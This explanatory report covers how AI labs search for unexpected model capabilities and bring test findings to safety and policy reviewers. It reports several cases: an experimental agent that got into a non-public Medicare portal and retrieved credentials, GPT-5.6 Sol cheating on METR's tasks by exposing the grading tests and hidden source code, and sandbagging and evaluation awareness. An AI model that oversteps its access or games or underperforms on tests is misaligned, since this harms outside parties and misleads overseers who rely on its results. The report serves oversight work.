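# Bringing safety and policy teams into the search for unexpected capabilities in frontier AI models

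## Why test findings need safety and policy review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models by training a neural network on huge amounts of data until it gets good at predicting text and carrying out tasks. Developers do not specify everything the finished model will be able to do, so they test it to find out. Sometimes they find an unexpected capability, which is an ability they did not aim for, did not forecast, or forecast to be weaker. The ability may be harmless, such as knowing another language. But if the model is skilled at breaking into computer systems, somebody has to decide whether to continue training it, whether staff may use it, whether to release it and which governments to tell. The people who first see the test result may have no power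 over these decisions, so the central question is whether it reaches someone who does while there is still time to act.

Testing is also better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. In *AI governance challenges part 1*, the Centre for Future Generations describes a developer who wants to prove that a model cannot lie. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that it can, but a hundred tests without a lie show only that the model did not lie in those tests. Nobody has a full list of a model's abilities, so nobody can say what share of them testers have found.

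### The basic terms

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. A model can fail a test despite having the capability because its developers trained it to refuse the topic, it lacked a tool such as a web browser, or the prompt was poor. Elicitation is the attempt to remove these obstacles through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that tests without elicitation may significantly underestimate a model's capabilities. OpenAI's policy, which METR excerpts, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may later do in real use.

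Testers can start before the model is finished. Developers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and each one can go through the same tests. Meta's policy starts with evaluations on a first checkpoint.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which a company says stronger protections are needed. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections, called safeguards, include filters on what the model will answer, limits on who gets access, and security controls against theft of the model. A frontier safety framework is the published policy that specifies which protection or decision follows from a given test result.

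Internal deployment is use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, often before the public hears of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places it between research, where models run in sealed-off computing environments, and external deployment, where outside people and organisations get access. A framework that checks models only at public release would overlook this middle stage and miss everything that employees had already connected the models to.

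### Three kinds of surprise

Some abilities surprise developers because nobody tested for them. Large models mostly improve gradually as developers scale them up, but the Centre for Future Generations says some skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly and without warning. A company without a Farsi test will learn of that skill when somebody happens to type in Farsi. A dangerous skill could also stay hidden until a user came across it.

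An ability that developers expect can also arrive before the protections for it are ready. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity as a risk since 2023 and had defined levels for it in advance. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the most serious level. Many of the computing environments where staff trained and tested Astra did not yet meet the security standard for such a model. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

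Other surprises appear only when a model is given new tools or new training. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model trained to work alone for very long stretches. During limited internal use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests before restoring some of it. Like many real cases, this one involves both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

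Different kinds of unexpected capability need different remedies. To find abilities that nobody tested for, a company needs open-ended probing and people who will report something odd. To prepare for abilities that arrive earlier than expected, it needs to build safeguards well before they are needed. When new training or tools cause the unexpected ability, someone has to tell the testers that the model has changed, and that person is usually a researcher who is busy with other work.

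### What each group knows

Researchers know what went into the model's training, what changed since the last checkpoint, and which tools the model had during a test, all of which directly affect the score. If training has taught the model to refuse questions about pathogens, a low biology score may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and notes that this may require a separate variant of the model. A tester cannot easily make that variant without help from the people who train the model.

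Safety staff, who test for dangerous abilities and behaviour or build safeguards, understand both the threats and the tests. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly. That score can't be used to judge the danger until someone has worked out who would misuse the answers and what those people could already do. OpenAI's threshold for biology depends on whether the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have given. Judging this takes knowledge of laboratories and attackers, which a researcher who is very good at training neural networks may not have.

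Policy staff handle law, government relations, usage rules and public disclosure. They know which statute applies, which agency to contact, what the company has promised publicly and who outside the company could be harmed. For instance, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. A researcher might reasonably assume that the law doesn't cover in-house use.

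Real companies divide the work less neatly. OpenAI (2025) made its preparedness team responsible for forecasting and measuring dangerous capabilities, while its platform safety teams wrote and enforced the usage policies and passed what they learned back to the other safety teams. The company told the OECD that its risk assessment spans pre-training, post-training, product development and policy, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may also draw on outside experts and investigations of serious incidents. On paper, every kind of knowledge has a place in this process, but an Australian case from 2026 shows how a finding can still get lost.

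In June of that year an experimental OpenAI model, never intended for public release, was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics but got into the non-public side of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message until a routine sweep the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI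 Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

At least 29 days passed inside OpenAI after its staff wrote the finding down, and another nine passed inside the Australian government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that nobody had gone to ministers because people were treating it as "a technical situation" and looked for "technical counterparties", as KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said the company had wanted more facts before it spoke, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

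Even after the wait, accounts of what the model had accessed differed. The September email reported no evidence that it had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement, as set out in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

The choice of inbox and Kwon's explanation suggest that OpenAI's policy staff were not informed during those weeks, but nobody has said so publicly, and they may have known and agreed to wait. Still, finding the right contact in a foreign government is the kind of work a company employs policy staff to do. OpenAI deserves some credit for writing at all, since Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. He also said that the company had since alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

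The Medicare breach was an incident rather than a test result, and Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". It is relevant here because the model was in training and evaluation at the time, and because security staff recognised the problem but sent their technically correct report to people with no particular power to act.

### The first frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Written rules for handling such findings are recent. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in October and published a first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, lists identifying unknown risks among the framework's processes, so even the first version provided for unexpected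 findings.

The same framework created the Safety Advisory Group, with members from several parts of the company. MediaNama reported at the time that the Preparedness team would examine the models and send reports to the advisory group and the leadership, and that the leadership would make decisions, which the board of directors could veto. The framework scored models on four risk levels in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower.

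Other companies followed. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. All twelve covered safeguards at release and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight specified when the company would halt development. Only seven committed the company to eliciting the model's full capabilities, which is arguably the most important commitment for catching unforeseen ones.

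*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) cut the framework's four levels to two. "High" covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could open unprecedented ones. The update also set five conditions for tracking a capability closely: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

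The second condition is hard to apply to unexpected abilities, because an ability that nobody foresaw will rarely have a good measure ready. OpenAI responded by creating a separate set of "Research Categories" for areas that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the conditions. In 2025 these included working autonomously over long periods and undermining safeguards, roughly the areas in which its long-running model surprised the company a year later. Listing an area for research had evidently not been enough to get the right tests built in time.

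The Centre for Future Generations argues that a regime that depends on testing for specific capabilities cannot be sufficient protection, because models have abilities that nobody has tested for. It wants governments to add measures such as legal liability and controls on hardware. This seems to be a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it gives a company no reason to ignore a result it already has.

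### The path of a finding

Put together, the frameworks imply a path with five steps. Companies name and divide them differently, and OpenAI's version serves as the main example.

1. Test. Staff run capability evaluations on a checkpoint or a finished model, with enough elicitation to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

2. Confirm. A startling score may come from a fault in the test. Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, start with a cheaper screening and go on to a deeper assessment when the screening raises concern. Meta asks whether the model would really enable a particular threat scenario. At OpenAI the outcome goes into a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold.

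3. Review. The Safety Advisory Group reads that report together with a Safeguards Report on the protections, and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the group as cross-functional, while the company's summary of April 2025 calls its members "internal safety leaders", which leaves open how much of a voice policy staff have.

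4. Decide. OpenAI's leadership has the final word. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it needs them during development too, whether or not the company ever plans to release it.

5. Disclose. The company publishes its findings, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. If the finding affects somebody outside, the company also has to tell them. OpenAI has committed itself to publishing its preparedness findings with each frontier model release. The model that got into the Medicare portal was never due for release, so that commitment would not have brought the finding to light.

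## How laboratories look for capabilities they did not expect

Most testing looks for dangers that somebody has already identified. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. Testers can compare a new model with an old one, check whether the new model removes a known obstacle to causing harm, or simulate an attack. The report's examples date from early 2025.

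### Three types of assessment

In a relative capability assessment, testers run a new model and an older one on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and compare the scores. If the new model scores consistently lower than one the company has already judged safe enough to release, the testers infer that the new model is safe enough too. Most benchmarks run automatically, so the comparison takes only days. Testers include general benchmarks as well as specialised ones on biology or programming, because a general test can pick up a jump in ability that a specialised one misses.

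If testers underestimated the old model, comparing the new one with it will probably lead them to underestimate the new one as well. They can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that has learned to operate a computer might do worse than its predecessor on written questions and still be more useful to an attacker, so the Forum expects subject experts to consider such abilities separately. Developers may also decide in advance how large a rise in benchmark scores will trigger a fuller assessment, even for a model that seems far from any threshold. This rule is meant to catch unexpected jumps in ability, but those jumps no longer show in the scores once the best models are close to 100 per cent.

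In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify what currently stops people from causing severe harm. They might decide, for example, that novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills. Testers would then check whether the model can supply those skills, perhaps by asking it to troubleshoot virology experiments and comparing its answers with those of human specialists. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, the company can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

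The weak point is the choice of bottleneck. The Forum gives the example of inventing a new biological threat, which experts agree is an obstacle. A model that is bad at inventing threats may still help an attacker in untested ways. An attacker could combine two models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, even though each would fail the assessment alone. A model that fails with today's tools may also pass with next year's.

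In threat simulation, testers act out a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes and measure how much difference the model makes. This relies less on guessing which obstacle matters. In cybersecurity, testers might let the model attack a test network from start to finish without human help. In biology, they can give the same laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, only one of which may use the model. The difference in success between the groups is called uplift. Reviewers want to know how much the model would help a real attacker, and uplift comes closer to measuring that than any benchmark score.

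An uplift study still differs from a real attack because the testers provide a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which an attacker would have to obtain. A small study can also miss a real effect by chance. Because these studies cost so much, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to particular models. A reviewer may therefore see uplift figures for a different model from the one awaiting a decision.

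### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off.

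The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They used a harmless virus for tasks that modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

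Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI models (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily account for the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The detailed results look somewhat better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after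 seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose beforehand.

The trial supports the conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete this work in eight weeks, and that they probably didn't multiply success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. It does not show that the models gave no help, because success rates were much lower than the roughly 19 and 40 per cent the researchers had planned for. At those lower rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

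This trial is also not enough reason to declare a 2026 model safe, because the participants used older models and often used them poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the funders had no authority over the design.

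The trial gives reviewers a reason to distrust high benchmark scores as a measure of danger from novices. The best models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, but experts write those questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and participants with AI help asked for the right materials about as often as those without it.

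### Open-ended search

All three types of assessment begin with a danger that someone has thought of. To find other abilities, people have mostly relied on trial and error, giving a new model their favourite puzzles. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had an AI model do the searching instead. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a second copy of the same model.

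The system works in a loop:

1. It keeps an archive of the tasks found so far, starting with a few trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. The scientist sees a random sample of them.

2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes the code to run and score them. It checks its own work for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.

3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".

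4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning step by step. Code scores answers that have a single correct solution, and an AI judge scores the rest. The archive records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.

Lu and colleagues ran the loop 5,000 times with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in both roles. It produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, from legal interpretation to recipes, at about ten cents a task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online. It also made a simple arithmetic mistake, starting with 5, adding 3, multiplying by 2, subtracting 4 and getting 10 instead of 12. Both results were surprising, and a team working from a list of dangers would have had no reason to look for either.

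The search was far from complete after 5,000 rounds, as about a fifth of the proposals still counted as new. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, including some on quantum-inspired biology and invented languages that the first search had not covered. The results therefore depend on which model runs the search, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

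They also asked people recruited through an online survey service to check the results. The participants considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. Their agreement with the automated judge gave an F1 score of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines the share of answers passed by the automated judge that were correct with the share of correct answers that it passed.

That figure makes the judge look better than it was. People had marked about 79 per cent of the answers correct, so a judge that passed everything would have scored about 0.88. People marked 21.5 per cent of the answers wrong, and the judge passed most of these (17.0 per cent of all answers). It rejected only about 8 per cent of the answers that people had accepted. For a company looking for dangerous abilities, passing a wrong answer is a better mistake than rejecting a correct one, because staff can investigate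 a false alarm. Still, someone needs to check a discovery before it goes to reviewers, especially as the judge and the participants agreed less on very difficult tasks, and dangerous abilities are likely to involve difficult tasks.

The experiments used only written tasks with a single reply, so they could not have found an ability that depends on hours of work with tools. Lu and colleagues advise using the method alongside existing safety tests, which seems right. It can identify abilities that merit closer study with few resources.

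### What fifty failed attempts can rule out

Even when testers look for the right skill, they can miss it because they stop too soon. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of computer system, but succeeds in only 2 per cent of attempts. Write p for the chance of success in one attempt and n for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, the probability that all of them fail is

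(1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a skill, testers who make 50 attempts will miss it entirely about 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50). A user with no special talent who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100).

In practice testers do not know p, so after n attempts with no successes they estimate how large it could still be. They commonly find the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For a small p the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty failures give an upper bound of about 6 per cent. If the true rate were that high, a user with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers need about 150 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 2 per cent, and about 3,000 to reach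 0.1 per cent. Running 3,000 attempts is easy with quiz questions but would be very expensive for a task that takes the model several hours.

The assumption that attempts are independent often fails. Suppose the skill works every time with one phrasing of the request and never with 49 others. A tester who picks one phrasing at random and repeats it 50 times has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing, although the average success rate over all the phrasings is still 2 per cent. Testers therefore learn much more from varied attempts than from repeated ones. Once one user finds the phrasing that works and posts it online, everyone else can succeed at the first attempt.

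The calculation also assumes that the user can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer can easily tell whether they got in, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols may not know which two are correct. A reviewer who reads "no successes" should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made, how much the attempts differed, and whether a real user could tell a good answer from a bad one.

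### Why a model may score below its ability

The 2 per cent depends partly on the testers' methods as well as on the model. A better prompt, or giving the model a tool it lacked, might raise it to 20 per cent. The Forum recommends that testers match their elicitation effort to what the relevant attackers could manage. Matching a well-funded group can mean removing the model's refusals and training it further on the dangerous skill, while publicly known tricks may be enough to match an amateur.

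Testers also need to work out why the model failed. If the cause was a bad prompt or a broken tool, they can fix it and try again. Other limitations might stop most attackers but not one with the right equipment. A failure is reassuring only if it comes from something the model fundamentally cannot do. Since users often find better techniques within months of a release, the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for improvement or putting an expiry date on the result. An expiry date would be especially useful to policy staff, who may still rely on a test long after the testers have moved on to the next model.

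A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When the Forum wrote its report, it did not yet consider sandbagging by a model acting on its own a significant risk. Anthropic takes the possibility more seriously in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could lower its performance on a test of dangerous abilities because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release or reduce later monitoring. Kumari reports these as possibilities and gives no count of actual cases. Surprisingly low scores are therefore worth investigating as well as high ones. Some developers also compare a model's answers across tests and read its written reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

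To sandbag on its own initiative, a model has to notice that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves differently in tests misleads testers even if it doesn't intend to deceive them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure evaluation awareness in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, and how readily they did so. When not prompted to consider whether they were being tested, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview showed less evaluation awareness than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

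The result for Opus 4.5 Preview could be good news, but it is hard to interpret because a model may recognise a test without showing it. Kumari reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. More realistic tests should help, and UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* explains that the institute has since expanded its own. For now, a reviewer can treat any measured level of evaluation awareness as a minimum.

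### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, and got three very different results from the same data. METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to many hours, then calculating the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a longer horizon can do more work alone, so the measurement is relevant to decisions about dangerous abilities.

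Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with attempts like these:

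| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Under the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When cheating was counted as success, Sol was far ahead of both. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the test had few long tasks to begin with, as only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three resulting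 figures a robust measurement.

Each scoring rule suits a different purpose. To measure how much ordinary programming Sol can do, a reader should count cheating as failure, because a stolen answer is no use to an employer. Someone worried about what Sol could achieve by ignoring the rules has reason to look at the higher figures, since extracting hidden source code also takes skill. A safety reviewer who receives only "11.3 hours" would see that Sol scored below the existing record, but might never learn that the testers had caught it breaking into their materials, which is arguably the more important finding.

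Even so, METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The trend is weak evidence here, because an unexpected capability is by definition one that people did not forecast, so the judgement depends mostly on the scores OpenAI supplied. It may well be right, but a reviewer should know that it isn't based on the time-horizon measurement.

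### What should accompany a score

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives recommendations for testing a model's propensity to cause harm rather than its capabilities, but many of the same faults affect both kinds of test. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warns a model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or because it found a shortcut to a passing grade. AI judges may also mark an answer safe because it includes a warning, even when it contains the harmful information too.

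Anthropic is particularly critical of single-question tests, because a model may refuse a harmful request at first and then give way after several follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. The same approach makes sense for capabilities, since one question shows little of what a persistent user could get a model to do.

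Small design choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and what order the options appear in, can also change a test's result. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to state the statistical uncertainty and document the set-up so that others can repeat the test. It also wants measurement specialists to design tests with subject experts, who can identify realistic risks and decide what a good answer looks like. Safety staff who see a test only after it has run can question the score but can no longer add cases that the researchers overlooked.

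Good documentation will not close the gap between a test and real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is hard to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Safety precautions can widen the gap. Ryan reports that Anthropic paused many evaluations that give a model internet access after incidents during its own tests. This makes testing safer, but a model tested offline may be able to do considerably more once it is online, so the reviewers deciding on its release need to know whether it had internet access during testing.

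## When testing and review happen, from training to release

A model at OpenAI must pass a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model, according to the account OpenAI published on 18 November 2026.

### The three stages

During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, computing environments that limit what it can reach. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm at this stage, so it depends mostly on containment and monitoring. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI tests the several barriers around the model by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

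Staff also test the model's alignment and its "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives OpenAI's reasons for controlling a model more tightly in the laboratory than in public. A model in research has not finished its safety training or reviews. Researchers may also run it on a far larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

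Internal deployment takes the model out of the sandbox, for example into a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring than it did during research.

Before this step, 日本時事新聞 reports, the model must undergo further tests of alignment and monitorability. Some look for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. The same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons apply to employees and the public. By default, employees must also use a tool that assesses risky actions in Codex and refers them back to the user. Monitors check everything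 the model does, especially when data leaves the company.

These tests mostly concern behaviour, but OpenAI says it also judges at each stage whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities. The people who judge this therefore need a recent capability result before employees get the model, possibly months before anyone drafts a system card.

External deployment brings many more users, some of whom will try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI runs more safety evaluations before release, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and has outsiders test its most capable models. Staff also review alerts from internal deployment to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, people and AI agents search for misuse, and can combine evidence from several accounts that each looked harmless alone.

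It is less clear how much independent review a model gets along the way. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board. This wording permits review by the group without requiring it, so it is unclear whether a team that wants to give a new model to every employee must consult the group. OpenAI uses similar wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development.

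OpenAI may be stricter in practice than its wording requires, and it has a firm duty to protect a Critical model during development. But it can meet this duty only if someone tests the model at that stage and tells a person who can act on the result.

### Early warnings during training

Developers cannot run a full assessment on every checkpoint, so they need a less demanding way to decide when one is due. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this process starts before training, when researchers and testers look at how much computing power the planned run will use, whether it includes a major improvement to the algorithm, and whether the company plans a major launch for the model. Some companies skip the full assessment for models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, unless the model is specialised, for instance because it learned mainly from biological sequences.

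If the testers expect a large jump in capabilities, they can work out the possible threats in advance. They may then recommend closer monitoring, extra safeguards or changes to the training data, all of which are easier to arrange before a run than halfway through.

During training, developers can track what the Forum calls leading indicators, which are quick measurements that may give early signs of a jump in ability. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers can measure it on scientific or technical writing before the model is ready for ordinary test questions. They compare the results with the pattern from earlier models, and a sharp departure in either direction is a reason to investigate.

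If further tests confirm a dangerous ability, the company can tighten security for the rest of the training run, restrict access or add protections before any employee uses the model. The Forum suggests that a company may also let only essential teams use a model with a large jump in ability until the safeguards are in place.

Indicators like these can show that something has changed, but they do not reliably show what the model can now do. OpenAI nevertheless wants to give perplexity a larger role. On 30 November 2026 it proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability, with perplexity and other evaluations as the common measure, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step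 reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Pachocki's second concession seems especially important for unexpected capabilities. OpenAI's long-running model surprised the company by persisting for hours at its work, and a measure of text prediction would probably have given little warning of that. Developers also need indicators for the later part of training, when a model learns by attempting tasks. The Forum mentions using increasingly difficult tasks and giving partial credit on the hard ones, which can show progress before the model completes anything dangerous.

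How early a full assessment has to happen depends on the kind of danger. An amateur criminal generally needs a widely available model, so the Forum accepts that tests for such misuse can wait until closer to release. A model that acts on its own, deceives its testers or would be valuable to a well-equipped thief can be dangerous during training. Tests for these dangers have to come earlier, even though an unfinished model is harder to test.

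### How far below the threshold to act

The Forum sets no fixed number of months between tests. The right interval depends on how fast the ability is growing and how long the company needs to respond. If the ability doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six. Between tests, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. A model just below the threshold in January could have a successor at nearly three times the threshold by the next test in July. To avoid this, the company needs a trigger, a lower level at which it starts to prepare. In this example, the trigger must be no higher than about 35 per cent of the threshold (1 divided by 2.8).

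Even that assumes the safeguards are ready on the day of the test. If the company needs two weeks to confirm a result and two months to build the safeguards, it has to allow for 8.5 months of growth, which lowers the trigger to 23 per cent. The table shows how the trigger changes with the interval, still assuming the ability doubles every four months.

| Time between tests | Highest safe trigger if safeguards are ready | Highest safe trigger if the response takes 2.5 months |
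|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% of threshold | 23% of threshold |
| 3 months | 59% | 39% |
| 1 month | 84% | 55% |

Testing every month is a big improvement, but a company with no safeguards ready still has to act when a score reaches about half the threshold. Building safeguards early therefore matters as much as testing often. This is also a reason to tell safety and policy staff about a rising score before it crosses any threshold, since they need the 2.5 months.

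The calculation works only for measures that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete, and not for the percentage of correct answers in a quiz, which stops at 100. The growth rate is also uncertain. If the doubling time fell to three months, the ability would grow fourfold between six-monthly tests, and the trigger would drop to 25 per cent even with safeguards ready. If poor elicitation draws out only half of what the model can do, testers need to halve the trigger as well.

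A low trigger means more false alarms and more expensive assessments. The Forum notes that developers may prefer to assess too many models, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

A fixed schedule also cannot catch a sudden jump in capabilities from a new tool or training method, so a company needs to retest when the model changes. European rules combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by such changes. Under these rules, OpenAI commits to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This applies to reports rather than tests, but the same arrangement would make sense for both.

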